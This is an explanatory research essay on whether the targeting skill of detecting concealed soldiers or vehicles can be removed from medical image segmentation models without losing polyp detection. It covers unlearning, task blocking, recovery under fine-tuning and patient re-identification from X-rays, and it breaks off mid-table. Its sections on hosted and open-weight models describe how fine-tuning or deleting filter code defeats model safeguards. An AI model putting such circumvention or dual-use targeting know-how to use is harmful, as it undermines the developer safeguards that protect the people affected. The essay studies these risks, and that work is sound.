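# Can an AI model refuse targeting tasks and keep its medical skills when both use the same representations?

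## What it means to remove one skill and keep another

Selective capability removal means trying to change an AI model so that it loses one skill but keeps its others. A capability is the ability to perform one type of task, such as outlining a growth in a medical image or detecting a vehicle in an aerial image. Developers are interested in removal because many capabilities have both harmless and harmful uses. Removal is hard when both uses rely on the same representations inside the model.

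A model that outlines polyps in colonoscopy video could be adapted to outline soldiers in a forest or vehicles under netting by training it on new images. Polyps are growths on the bowel wall that can turn malignant, and they often have blurred edges and look much like the tissue around them. In both tasks, the model has to mark the pixels of an object that blends into its background. Computer scientists call this marking of pixels segmentation. *Concealed Object Detection* (Fan, Ji and colleagues, 2021) defines the concealed version of the task as giving each pixel a label of 1 if it belongs to the concealed object and 0 if it does not. This definition covers both uses. The output has no class names such as "soldier" or "polyp", so a developer cannot forbid one of the tasks by blocking its class.

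The pair is an illustration, though real work comes close to it. In *Utilizing Grounded SAM for self-supervised frugal camouflaged human detection* (2024), Pijarowski, Wolpert and colleagues, a team mostly from the sensor maker Hensoldt Optronics, took two models built to find camouflaged animals rather than polyps and retrained them on pictures of camouflaged people in forests. *SAM2-Adapter* (2024) describes one general segmentation model adapted to both camouflaged objects and polyps. *Discriminative context-aware network for camouflaged object detection* lists military target detection and medical image analysis among the uses of a single technique.

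### Encoders, heads and fine-tuning

A neural network receives a picture as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called weights or parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. In training, a program repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the correct ones and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Programmers don't specify which features each layer should detect. Early layers usually come to respond to edges and patches of color, and later ones to textures and parts of objects, because those responses help reduce the error.

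A representation of a picture is the list of numbers that the network computes for it inside its layers. A feature is a property of the picture that the representation encodes, such as a faint edge or a break in the texture. Engineers commonly divide an image model into an encoder *E*, which turns a picture *x* into a representation *z* = *E*(*x*), and a smaller task head *h*, which turns the representation into an answer *y* = *h*(*z*). A head that produces a full mask of pixels is usually called a decoder. For example, *SAM3-UNet* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a small adapter and a light decoder after the image encoder of SAM3, a large general-purpose segmentation model.

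One encoder can feed several heads. If a developer deletes the head for vehicles and keeps the one for polyps, the encoder still computes the same features, so anyone who has the encoder and some labeled pictures can train a new vehicle head. To remove the features themselves, the developer has to change the encoder, which the polyp head also uses. Two capabilities are entangled, to varying degrees, when they depend on the same features or weights, so that changing one changes the other.

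Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller set of new data. It may change every weight or very few. *How Does SAM-3 Adapt?* (Kazakov, Javat and Cakir, 2026) compared both approaches on medical scans, remote-sensing images and pictures of materials. For the scans, full fine-tuning adjusted all 458 million of the model's parameters. LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices alongside them, adjusted 2.19 million, or about half of one percent. When such a small change is enough for a new task, the model probably already had most of what the task requires. This helps a hospital that wants medical skills and, equally, anyone who wants targeting skills.

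### The parts of targeting

"Targeting" covers several capabilities. The US military's targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), divides the handling of a fast-moving case into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means using sensors to detect something that might be a target. Fixing means establishing what it is and exactly where it is, and tracking means keeping it under observation as it moves. The decision to attack comes only in the fourth step, when staff check the object against the commander's aims and the law of war, estimate the collateral damage and choose the means. The manual treats the first three steps as work for sensors and intelligence, and the next two as work for decision-makers and the forces that carry out their decisions.

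Of the skills used in targeting, detection is the one that medicine clearly needs too, because a model that cannot pick out a faint object against a similar background is no use for finding early lesions.

Identification is more mixed, because it covers recognizing both types of object and individual people. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) shows that recognizing an object's type can be hard even when detecting the object is easy. Its test pictures of camouflaged military vehicles are mostly close-ups in which the vehicle is clearly visible, and the difficulty is telling similar vehicles apart. Doctors also need to distinguish types, such as benign and malignant growths, but knowing how a Leopard 2 tank differs from an M1A2 has no medical use. A model can outline a polyp without recognizing the patient, although a medical model might encode identity even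 if nobody intended it to.

Tracking means following one object from frame to frame. Colonoscopy video requires a limited form of this, since the camera moves and a polyp can slip out of view. But it is easy to overstate how much medical and targeting software overlap. Kazakov and colleagues ran a "tracker" version of SAM-3 on CT and MRI scans. They used it to outline structures inside boxes supplied in advance, which doesn't involve following anything.

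Choosing whom to strike is a separate task from perception. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe systems that reportedly nominate people by comparing data on their habits with data on existing suspects. Such a system needs no image encoder. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds, in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, that humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. Blanchard and Bruun also point out that the same equipment can either advise or act. Depending on how it is configured and commanded, the Patriot missile system either leaves the decision to engage to an operator (manual mode) or engages by itself ("auto-fire" mode).

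A polyp model does not contain the decision to strike, so a developer cannot remove it. A developer could plausibly remove recognition of particular vehicles or people, since the polyp task has no obvious need for it. Detection of concealed objects is the difficult skill to remove, because it is the one that a weapon's sensor and a colonoscope most clearly share.

### Declining, being unable, and staying unable

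A developer who promises that a model "won't do" something may have any of three aims in mind.

The weakest form of removal is refusal, in which the model declines the request but keeps the capability. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company trains its language models to refuse harmful requests and screens their inputs and outputs, and acknowledges that neither measure changes the knowledge stored in the model. A pure segmentation model can't decline a request in conversation. Its nearest equivalent would be a filter that inspects the image or the prompt and returns a blank mask.

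Capability removal goes further, leaving the model unable to perform the task however a user asks. Developers can attempt this through unlearning, which is training done after the main training and meant to remove chosen knowledge or skills. They can also try data filtering, which leaves material on a topic out of the training data.

The third aim is that nobody can cheaply make the model able again. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, who count a drone turned into a weapon among the misuses they fear, call their approach task blocking: training a model so that later fine-tuning for a chosen task is costly or fails. They measure success against a model with random weights, one that has learned nothing. Give an attacker *n* labeled examples of the blocked task, and the released model's advantage is

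advantage(*n*) = best score from fine-tuning the released model − best score from training the random one

with the same examples and the same budget for trying out settings. If the advantage is zero or less, the attacker gains nothing by starting from the released model. Where examples are plentiful, Henderson and colleagues propose measuring the computing power saved instead.

The third aim concerns how much work an attacker has to do. Somebody with enough pictures and computers can always train a vehicle detector from scratch, and no change to a medical model will prevent that. The work can also be small. Pijarowski and colleagues estimate that labeling one camouflage picture takes up to an hour, and in one set of experiments they fine-tuned on samples of between one and 50 pictures, so the largest sample would take at most 50 hours to label. The pictures came from a public dataset, so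 an attacker could skip the labeling.

### Three tests

Research on unlearning usually works with two collections of data, a forget set that stands for what the model should lose and a retain set that stands for what it should keep. *To forget is to preserve* (2026) states the two matching criteria for medical segmentation. After unlearning, the model should perform poorly on the forget set. On the retain set it should perform about as well as before, and ideally as well as a model retrained on the retain set alone. In that work the forget set consists of scans from particular patients, and the retain set is simply everything else. A skill is harder to pin down than a list of patients, and the possibility of fine-tuning adds a further requirement. For the polyp model, success would mean passing three tests:

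1. The blocked skill is gone.
2. Related skills remain.
3. The removal lasts under fine-tuning.

Poor performance is weaker evidence that a skill has been removed than it seems. Henderson and colleagues warn that if training pushes a model to be as wrong as possible on a yes-or-no task, the model may swap the labels, which still reveal the right answers. Segmenting concealed objects is a yes-or-no task for every pixel. A model that marked everything except the soldier would score terribly, but anyone could invert the mask to find him. A better standard is that the model be no more informative than one that never learned the skill.

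The wording of a prompt can also affect whether a test finds a skill. Pijarowski and colleagues tried five prompts on Grounded SAM, a system that outlines whatever a text phrase describes, without training it on pictures of camouflaged people (a zero-shot test). The prompts "person" and "human" did not outline the camouflaged people well enough, but "soldier" did. This was a quick comparison by eye, but a tester who had stopped at "person" might have concluded that the system lacked the skill.

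The second test depends on which related skills the tester picks. If a model can no longer find concealed vehicles but can still outline a hip bone on an X-ray, that is very weak evidence that it has kept related skills. Polyps are a far better check, and so are early lung infections, which Fan and colleagues also treat as a concealed-object problem. It is just as unclear what belongs in the forget set. *Anabranch Network for Camouflaged Object Segmentation* (2021) describes CAMO, a widely used camouflage dataset built using internet searches for both "hidden animals" and "camouflaged soldier", so a model trained on it to find wildlife may already have been trained on some images of soldiers. Finding hidden people can also be useful, since rescuers look for survivors in snow. Henderson and colleagues leave it to the model's creator to decide what counts as the harmful task and to collect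 examples of it.

In the third test, the tester acts as an attacker, fine-tuning the model on the blocked task and checking for recovery, the return of the removed capability. The tester must try hard to restore it. Henderson and colleagues, for example, gave their simulated attacker 50 fine-tuning trials to find good settings. None of the tests means much alone, because a model with scrambled weights would pass the first and third perfectly.

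### Hosted and open-weight models

How much a developer needs from these tests depends on who holds the weights. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send in pictures, so the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Refusal may be enough in that setting, as long as nobody finds a way around it.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that developers cannot recall such a model after release, and that users can get past its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning. An external filter is even easier to remove. Henderson and colleagues mention that users could strip the one on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting a few lines of code. The third test is therefore the one that matters against a determined user of an open-weight model. Hosting and careful vetting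 can also fail. Meta released its Llama language model only to approved applicants, and copies soon spread over file-sharing networks. Even if a developer successfully restricts one model, a malicious user can switch to an equally good unrestricted one.

### What nobody seems to have tried

We found no published experiment in which researchers removed a medical image model's ability to detect concealed people or vehicles and then tested its medical skill, though one may exist. The evidence so far is indirect, and each piece differs from this case in a different way.

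*Erase to Retain* (2025) covers unlearning in medical segmentation networks, which are the right kind of model, but it removes information about lesions and blood vessels in the eye. *Deep learning and transfer learning for brain tumor detection and classification* applies training on camouflaged animals to tumor detection, which bears on whether the two tasks share features but leaves open whether they can be separated. Pijarowski and colleagues added the worrying skill to a model and had no reason to block it. Henderson and colleagues and Anthropic did study blocking and removal, but in language models, with skills such as guessing a person's gender from a biography or predicting text about virology. Anthropic lists as an open problem that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. Applying the language results to a polyp model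 means assuming that its encoder separates skills, or fails to, in much the same way, and none of these experiments tested that assumption.

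## How finding lesions and finding hidden objects use the same features

A network that finds polyps and a network that finds hidden vehicles can overlap in three ways. They can share an architecture, meaning the same arrangement of layers, but have separately trained weights. They can start from the same encoder, which two teams then fine-tune for different tasks. Or a single set of final weights can do both jobs. Papers that describe a camouflage model as "extended" to polyps usually mean only that the architecture is shared, which makes it no harder to remove the targeting skill and keep the medical one. The other two kinds of sharing do make it harder, because the model for one task then contains features for the other.

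### Why the two tasks look alike

*Spider* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes context-independent concepts from context-dependent ones. A car is context-independent because it is recognizable on a motorway or in a showroom. Camouflage is context-dependent, since a moth hidden against the right bark is easy to see on white paper. The paper counts medical lesions as context-dependent, along with shadows and glass. Organs have fairly fixed shapes and appearances, but a lesion is mostly recognizable by how it differs from the tissue around it.

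The two tasks also share practical difficulties. In *Camouflaged Object Detection via Context-aware Cross-level Fusion*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) name very low contrast at the object's boundary and large variation in size and shape as the main obstacles to detecting camouflaged objects. In *Feature Aggregation and Propagation Network for Camouflaged Object Detection*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2022) list nearly the same obstacles for polyps.

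Concealment can even be measured without knowing what the object is. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Look Where Camouflage Breaks*, use two quantities. The first is regional resemblance. Their program describes each pixel by its color, the strength of the local gradient and the local variation, then compares the pixels inside the object with those in a ring of background around it. If the two groups have means μ⁺ and μ⁻ and covariance matrices Σ⁺ and Σ⁻, and Σ̄ is the average of the two matrices, then

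R = exp(−D₁ − D₂), where

D₁ = ⅛ (μ⁺ − μ⁻)ᵀ Σ̄⁻¹ (μ⁺ − μ⁻) and D₂ = ½ log( det Σ̄ / √(det Σ⁺ · det Σ⁻) ).

R equals 1 when the object and its surroundings have identical statistics, and falls toward 0 as they diverge. The second quantity, B, measures how faint the outline is. At each point on the boundary, the program divides the color difference across the edge by the color variation on either side, and caps this contrast at 1. B is 1 minus the weighted average of the contrasts. A combined score is high only when both R and B are high, because an object with matching texture but a crisp outline is still easy to see. Neither formula contains a term for the type of object. Zhang and colleagues built the measurements into a network that uses them to select regions to examine in more detail, and used the same design for camouflaged animals and polyps.

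Camouflage images may well be closer to medical images than ordinary photographs are. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) point out that a typical photograph has one clear subject, while doctors look for small red dots in retinal images and local white patches in chest X-rays. In *Towards Real Zero-Shot Camouflaged Object Segmentation without Camouflaged Annotations*, Lei, Fan and colleagues (2024) found a similar contrast inside neural networks. Models trained on conspicuous objects mostly compared distant parts of the picture, whereas models trained on camouflage also compared neighboring patches. Neither study directly measured how close camouflage images are to medical ones.

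### The same design, trained twice

Several networks built for one of the two tasks do well at the other after retraining. Zhou and colleagues designed FAP-Net to find camouflaged objects, with one module for edges and another for objects of different sizes. They trained it on two polyp datasets and compared it with PraNet, a network designed to find polyps. On ETIS, a polyp dataset that neither network had trained on, FAP-Net reached a Dice score of 0.717, compared with 0.628 for PraNet. The Dice score is twice the area where the predicted and true masks overlap, divided by the sum of the two masks' areas, so 1 is a perfect match. On Kvasir, whose pictures resemble the training data, the two networks scored almost the same (0.902 and 0.898).

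Networks designed to find lesions can also find camouflaged objects. Zhou and colleagues compared PraNet with SINet, a network designed for camouflage, after training both on the CAMO dataset. When tested on the same dataset, PraNet scored 0.788 and SINet 0.756 on a measure of how well the predicted shape matches the true one. U-Net, the standard design for biomedical images, also carries over to some extent. Zhao and colleagues describe its U-shaped layout, an encoder followed by a decoder, as the basic framework for all context-dependent segmentation, and they used a plain U-Net as their baseline for camouflage, shadows and glass as well as lesions.

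These results show that the same processing steps suit both tasks. They are only weak evidence that the trained networks contain the same features, because each network learned its weights from its own set of images. A hospital that uses an architecture designed to find camouflaged objects hasn't acquired a network that can find them. Developers also have nothing to remove here, because the designs are published.

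### The same starting encoder

Medical datasets are often small, so developers usually start from an encoder trained on other data. For years the standard source was ImageNet, roughly a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. A medical model that still relies on features learned from those photographs also contains features that could help find vehicles or people. If medical models don't need the ImageNet features, a hospital could start from random weights and avoid them.

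Raghu and colleagues tested this by training networks twice on the same medical images, once from random weights and once from ImageNet weights. On about 200,000 retinal photographs, starting from ImageNet weights helped very little. ResNet-50, which has 24 million parameters, scored 96.4% from random weights and 96.7% from ImageNet weights on a measure of how well it separated patients who needed referral from those who didn't. A network one-twentieth the size scored 95.8% either way. On chest X-rays, ImageNet weights helped with some conditions and slightly hurt with others. They helped more when the researchers cut the retinal training set to 5,000 images, raising ResNet-50's score from 92.2% to 94.6%. A smaller network gained only 0.3 points, however, and the researchers attributed most of the benefit to ResNet's size.

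They also compared each layer's responses before and after medical training, and found clear signs of feature reuse only in the lowest two layers (or groups of layers, in ResNet). But the lowest layers of large networks changed little even when training started from random weights, so a feature that survives fine-tuning may simply be unused. Part of the benefit of starting from ImageNet weights came from their overall scale rather than their features, since random weights with the same scale made training much faster.

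Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, replied that this was an isolated case: large datasets that look very unlike ImageNet, and only convolutional networks, the older design in which each layer scans small neighborhoods of pixels. They tried five medical datasets and added transformers, a newer design with fewer built-in assumptions about images. To isolate the contribution of features, they compared three starting points: random weights, random weights drawn to match the mean and variance of each ImageNet layer, and the ImageNet weights themselves. Only the third contains ImageNet features. Part of their results:

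| Dataset and number of images | Network | Random weights | Matched statistics only | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, about 25,300 | DeiT-S (transformer) | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 |
| Skin lesions, about 25,300 | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 |
| Retinal disease, 3,662 | DeiT-S | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 |
| Retinal disease, 3,662 | ResNet-50 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
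| Chest X-rays, 224,316 | DeiT-S | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 |
| Chest X-rays, 224,316 | ResNet-50 | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 |

Each dataset has its own scoring measure, so scores can be compared only within a row or between networks on the same dataset. The last row reproduces Raghu and colleagues' finding that ImageNet features add almost nothing. In the first row, by contrast, the transformer gained about 0.22 from the features, beyond what it gained from matched statistics. Skin photographs were also the closest of the five datasets to ImageNet by the distance measure that Matsoukas and colleagues used.

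Features probably matter for polyp segmentation, because the usual training set has only 1,450 images, fewer than any dataset in the table, and colonoscopy produces color pictures. This is an extrapolation, since all five datasets were for classifying images and neither team tested colonoscopy.

Matsoukas and colleagues found that feature reuse was concentrated in the early layers of transformers and spread more evenly through convolutional networks, while Raghu and colleagues found it only in the lowest layers. Zhou and colleagues' camouflage detector takes boundary information from the two lowest levels of its encoder because those levels preserve edges best. If this pattern holds for polyp models, the inherited features that a hospital most needs are the same edge and texture features that a camouflage detector needs, which would make the starting encoder a bad place to intervene.

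Developers have since moved from ImageNet to larger general encoders, which have an even wider range of uses. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) tests DINOv3, a general-purpose encoder, on X-ray, ultrasound, endoscopy, CT, MRI and PET images. Zhang and colleagues got their best camouflage scores with its predecessor, DINOv2. Kazakov and colleagues came closest to directly testing one starting model for both uses when they adapted SAM-3 to medical scans and remote-sensing images.

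A general encoder can supply the features for a task that the original model does badly. Lei and colleagues list camouflage scores for Segment Anything (SAM) and its successor, SAM 2, neither trained on the camouflage datasets. They use the weighted F-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how much of the object the mask covers with how much background it wrongly includes. On COD10K, the largest of the common camouflage training sets, SAM scored 0.673 and SAM 2 scored 0.271. Yet SAM2-Adapter turned SAM 2 into a strong segmenter of both camouflaged objects and polyps. A developer who tested SAM 2 as released might have concluded that it posed little risk.

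### One set of weights for both

Spider is the closest published model to the one in question, because it finds camouflaged objects and polyps with the same weights. Zhao and colleagues trained it once on eight tasks, four everyday (conspicuous objects, camouflaged objects, shadows and transparent objects) and four medical (polyps, COVID-19 lung infections, breast lesions and skin lesions).

Most multi-task networks have a separate head for each task. Spider instead builds a small filter from example pictures each time it runs:

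1. The user supplies a group of example images, each with a mask showing the kind of object wanted. These could be polyps, or camouflaged animals.
2. An encoder with fixed weights turns the examples into features. The network averages the features inside the masks to get a description of the objects, and averages those outside to get a description of the backgrounds.
3. It refines both descriptions by comparing them with all the features in the example group, so that they pick up what the examples have in common. The object description becomes a list of weights *w*, and the background description becomes an offset *b*.
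4. Meanwhile the main encoder and decoder turn the new picture into a list of features *f*(*p*) for every pixel *p*. This step is identical for all eight tasks.
5. The filter goes on at the very end. In simplified form, the score for each pixel is *w* · *f*(*p*) + *b*, and pixels with high scores make up the mask.

Switching from polyps to camouflage changes only *w* and *b*, so there is no separate camouflage head that a developer could delete to remove camouflage detection. Withholding the camouflage examples wouldn't help much either, since users can supply their own. In the published tests, 64 randomly chosen examples worked almost as well as a carefully selected set, though using only one lowered the camouflage score from 0.778 to 0.573. The example masks can also be rough. The camouflage score stayed above 0.77 when Zhao and colleagues shrank or thickened them.

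To see whether the tasks help each other, Zhao and colleagues also trained eight separate models with the same architecture and number of training steps. The joint model won on every task. For the six tasks with scores where higher is better, the results were:

| Task | Training images | Measure | Trained separately | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous objects | 10,548 | Weighted F-measure | 0.859 | 0.873 |
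| Camouflaged objects | 4,040 | Weighted F-measure | 0.754 | 0.778 |
| Polyps | 1,450 | Dice | 0.779 | 0.821 |
| COVID-19 lesions | 894 | Dice | 0.637 | 0.693 |
| Breast lesions | 486 | Dice | 0.775 | 0.835 |
| Skin lesions | 1,886 | Dice | 0.855 | 0.895 |

No run left out only the camouflage data, so the polyp row can't prove that camouflage pictures improve polyp detection. The polyp model may have gained from the other lesions, from the much larger set of conspicuous objects, or just from training on more pictures. The medical tasks had the fewest training images and gained the most, which fits the last explanation about as well as any other.

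The same row is more encouraging for a developer who wants to keep the skills apart. The separately trained polyp model saw no camouflage pictures and still reached 0.779. Dropping all seven other tasks lowered Dice by 0.042. Dropping only camouflage would presumably lower it less, but that would need to be tested.

Zhao and colleagues also gave Spider camouflage examples in place of polyp examples for a single colonoscopy picture, and the resulting filter still picked out the polyp. They suggest that camouflage data may therefore help with polyps. This is suggestive but thin evidence for shared features, because it is one picture, chosen for display, and the main network had already trained on polyps. The test shows that a filter built from pictures of hidden animals can respond to features the network computes for a polyp, but it doesn't show whether a network with no polyp training would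 compute those features.

A less prominent experiment in the same paper seems more informative. Zhao and colleagues trained a version of Spider on only four tasks: conspicuous objects, camouflage, polyps and COVID-19 lesions. Without any training on skin lesions, it scored 0.638 on them. They then fine-tuned it on shadows and then on transparent objects, changing only the last decoder layer and the part that builds the filters, which together hold less than 1% of the parameters. The skin-lesion score rose to 0.642 after the shadows and 0.707 after the transparent objects, although neither task was medical and the encoder never changed. So the encoder must already have been computing features that were useful for skin lesions, and training on transparent objects improved how the final layers used them. The evidence is limited, since this was one sequence of runs and the first step did almost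 nothing. But this kind of sharing would make narrow removal difficult, because two tasks with no obvious connection depended on the same encoder and the same final layers.

Better scores from joint training don't prove that two skills use the same features, because one network could hold separate features for each. Whether the two can be separated depends on the geometry of the network's representations, which Zhao and colleagues didn't examine in Spider. They list military reconnaissance among its possible applications, but write in their impact statement that no societal consequence needs specific mention.

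### Finding what the training never labeled

Lei and colleagues asked whether a model could segment camouflaged objects without training on any labeled ones. They froze the weights of a large pretrained encoder, added small trainable modules, and trained these on DUTS, a dataset of objects that stand out clearly from their backgrounds. During training, a language model's descriptions of the images helped the network learn finer distinctions.

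The resulting model scored a weighted F-measure of 0.717 on COD10K and 0.729 on CAMO. The same design trained on labeled camouflage scored 0.845 and 0.887, so the model without those labels kept more than four-fifths of the performance. A developer who uses the simplest form of data filtering, removing every camouflage dataset but keeping ordinary photographs with labeled objects, may therefore still end up with a decent camouflage detector. However, the frozen encoder's earlier training may have included some unlabeled pictures of hidden animals.

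On polyp images, the model scored 0.426 on Kvasir and 0.330 on ETIS without polyp training, while the same design reached 0.977 and 0.760 with it. The paper is inconsistent about which model produced the lower scores, so they may not be the missing test of whether camouflage skill carries over to polyps. The passage on polyps describes a pretrained camouflage model applied directly to polyp images. But the results table labels the model "ZS", for zero-shot, and everywhere else in the paper that label means the model trained on conspicuous objects in DUTS. The next passage, on underwater scenes, explicitly identifies its zero-shot model as the DUTS one.

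If the model was trained on camouflage images, the polyp scores show that weights tuned to find hidden animals also find polyps, though badly. If it was trained only on DUTS, the scores show a general ability to separate objects from backgrounds, which has nothing to do with camouflage. The text suggests that the model was trained on camouflage, but the table's label suggests that it was trained only on DUTS, so the polyp scores shouldn't count as evidence that camouflage training transfers to medicine.

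The scores are low on either reading, but on ETIS the model without polyp training came close to an older medical baseline, a U-Net trained on polyps that scored just 0.366. On Kvasir the U-Net was far ahead, with 0.794.

One comparison in the same tables suggests the opposite. GenSAM, a system that uses a language model to choose what Segment Anything outlines, scored 0.681 on camouflage in COD10K but only 0.090 on polyps in ETIS, though no one had tried to remove its ability to find polyps. The low polyp score may be due more to the language model's prompts than to the image features. If so, GenSAM has a polyp skill that its prompts don't use, which is closer to refusal than to removal.

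Zhang and colleagues trained their camouflage network afresh for polyps. They reused the camouflage weights unchanged on only one new task, finding defects on industrial surfaces. Testing those weights on colonoscopy images as well would have taken little work, and it could have partly settled whether finding lesions and finding hidden objects use the same features.

### Hidden animals and hidden soldiers

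All of this evidence relies on camouflage detection as a stand-in for targeting, but the standard datasets are a poor match for a battlefield. *The Making and Breaking of Camouflage* (2023) describes CHAMELEON, a test set of 76 pictures found by searching Google for "camouflaged animal". COD10K has 2,026 camouflaged test images, but all except 15 are in the flying, terrestrial, aquatic and amphibian groups. CAMO, the dataset from *Anabranch Network for Camouflaged Object Segmentation*, is a partial exception because it also includes soldiers. According to *Modality-Specific Hierarchical Enhancement for RGB-D Camouflaged Object Detection* (2026), the usual training set combines 3,040 images from COD10K with 1,000 from CAMO. Spider's camouflage training set also has 4,040 images, so it probably included some soldiers.

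Military camouflage may differ from animal camouflage. Printed fabric and netting don't have the texture of a moth's wing, and a vehicle has straight edges that camouflage has to break up. A target may cover only a few pixels in an aerial image and have no visible texture in an infrared one, and none of the Spider or Lei experiments used either kind of image. Features for detecting texture breaks and faint edges would plausibly help find a soldier in a forest, but the overlap is probably only partial, since Pijarowski and colleagues retrained their animal models on pictures of people.

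Apart from that work, published scores on camouflaged soldiers seem to be rare, though suitable pictures exist. *Camouflaged Instance Segmentation In-The-Wild* (2021) introduced a dataset of 5,500 images of people and more than 90 animal species. *MM-CamObj* (2024) describes a 2018 dataset made specifically for detecting camouflaged personnel in video frames from several natural settings. Someone could use those frames as Spider's example group, or train Spider on its four medical tasks alone and then measure how well it finds the soldiers. The second experiment would show how much of the targeting skill Spider gains from medical training alone.

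## Identity, race and gait in medical models

Recognizing a person is a different skill from spotting a hidden one, and researchers have tested medical models for it far more directly. Hospital image collections often record each patient's age, sex and race and contain several scans of the same person, so researchers can check whether a network has learned to identify patients or infer these traits. Some teams have also tried to remove this information and then measured how well the model still diagnosed disease. These experiments seem to be the closest published tests of removing a surveillance skill from a medical model.

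### Predicting race from scans

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a task that radiologists generally consider almost impossible. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen member of a group a higher score than a randomly chosen person outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

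On three large collections of chest X-rays, the networks identified patients as Asian, Black or White with AUCs between 0.97 and 0.99. The AUCs were between 0.91 and 0.98 when the researchers tested each network on the other two collections. They were somewhat lower for other types of image: 0.96 for chest CT (0.87 and 0.90 on CT scans from elsewhere), 0.91 for neck X-rays, 0.87 for hand X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms.

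Other traits that vary with race, such as body build and disease, seem to explain only part of the networks' performance. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the best model combining age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. Capping the brightness of the X-rays, to hide differences in bone density, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. But when Gichoya and colleagues trained on data with equal rates of disease across groups, the AUC fell to 0.75, and the article doesn't discuss why. Disease may contribute more than the other checks suggest, although balancing the data may also have left fewer images to train on.

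They then degraded the chest X-rays to find out where the signal was:

| Change to the X-ray | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing fine detail and keeping coarse shapes | Performance held until the picture was badly degraded |
| Removing coarse shapes and keeping fine detail | Performance stayed high even when radiologists couldn't tell that the picture was an X-ray |
| Lowering the resolution | AUC above 0.95 at 160 × 160 pixels or more, and still better than chance at 4 × 4 |
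| Adding noise | AUC of 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurring | AUC of 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Covering the regions that mattered most to the network | AUC of at least 0.67 |

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, divided the X-ray into nine squares. Deleting any one square left the AUC for White patients at 0.90 or 0.91. A single square from the top row alone gave 0.87 or 0.88, while the bottom middle square alone gave 0.60. The researchers added noise and blur only to the test images, so part of the drop in the noise and blur rows may be because the networks had never trained on such images.

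Gichoya and colleagues concluded that making medical models "colorblind" could be impossible, because they couldn't isolate the racial information. This conclusion goes further than their experiments, which changed the images but not a network's representation. Degrading an image takes information away from every task, including diagnosis, whereas an encoder can in principle ignore something plainly visible in its input. The results are strong evidence against the simple fix of filtering images before the model receives them.

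The finding may also depend on the type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that accurately predicted age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, including videos from other institutions. Their race predictions were less accurate, generalized poorly to other institutions and seemed to rely on known confounders.

### Matching scans to a patient

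Networks can also learn to recognize individual patients. In *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature* (2021), Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues trained a network to score how likely two chest X-rays are to show the same person. Two identical branches each process one X-ray, and further layers compare the results. The X-rays came from a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 people, with the names removed. The team trained the network on 800,000 pairs and tested it on 100,000 pairs from patients who were not in the training data.

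The AUC was 0.994. The network recognized 46,434 of the 50,000 pairs that showed the same person and wrongly matched 889 of the 50,000 that didn't. At that false-match rate of 1.8%, comparing one X-ray with those of 30,000 strangers would produce more than 500 false matches. Ranking is more useful to an attacker. When Packhäuser and colleagues sorted X-rays by similarity to a given one, the top result showed the right patient 99.6% of the time.

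One version of the network recognized 97% of same-person pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of those taken twelve years apart. New disease in the later X-ray made almost no difference. Maps of the pixels that influenced the network highlighted mainly the shape of the lungs and ribs, which a doctor needs to see, so a hospital can't simply crop out the part that identifies the patient. Recognizing patients did require a lot of training data, and the AUC fell to 0.861 when the network was trained on 100,000 pairs instead of 800,000.

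The immediate danger is to privacy, because someone with one named X-ray could find the same person's supposedly anonymous records. These networks could not track people in public, because they need chest X-rays. But *X-ray Recognition* (Liang, 2023) bases its X-ray matcher on the design of modern face-recognition networks, which learn to place images of the same person close together and images of different people far apart. Developers trained both X-ray networks specifically to match patients, so neither result shows that an ordinary diagnostic network can tell patients apart.

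### What diagnostic networks pick up by themselves

Researchers usually find out what a diagnostic network already represents by freezing its encoder and training a new final layer to predict something else. Banerjee and colleagues did this with a network trained to find disease in chest X-rays. The new layer predicted race with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86, well below what direct training achieved but far above chance. The 2022 article does not include this experiment.

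A result like this is easy to misread, as Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, showed by running the same test on encoders that had no reason to know anything about race. They used 127,118 chest X-rays from 42,884 patients and got these AUCs for race:

| Frozen encoder | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
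| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Trained on ImageNet photographs | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Random weights | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

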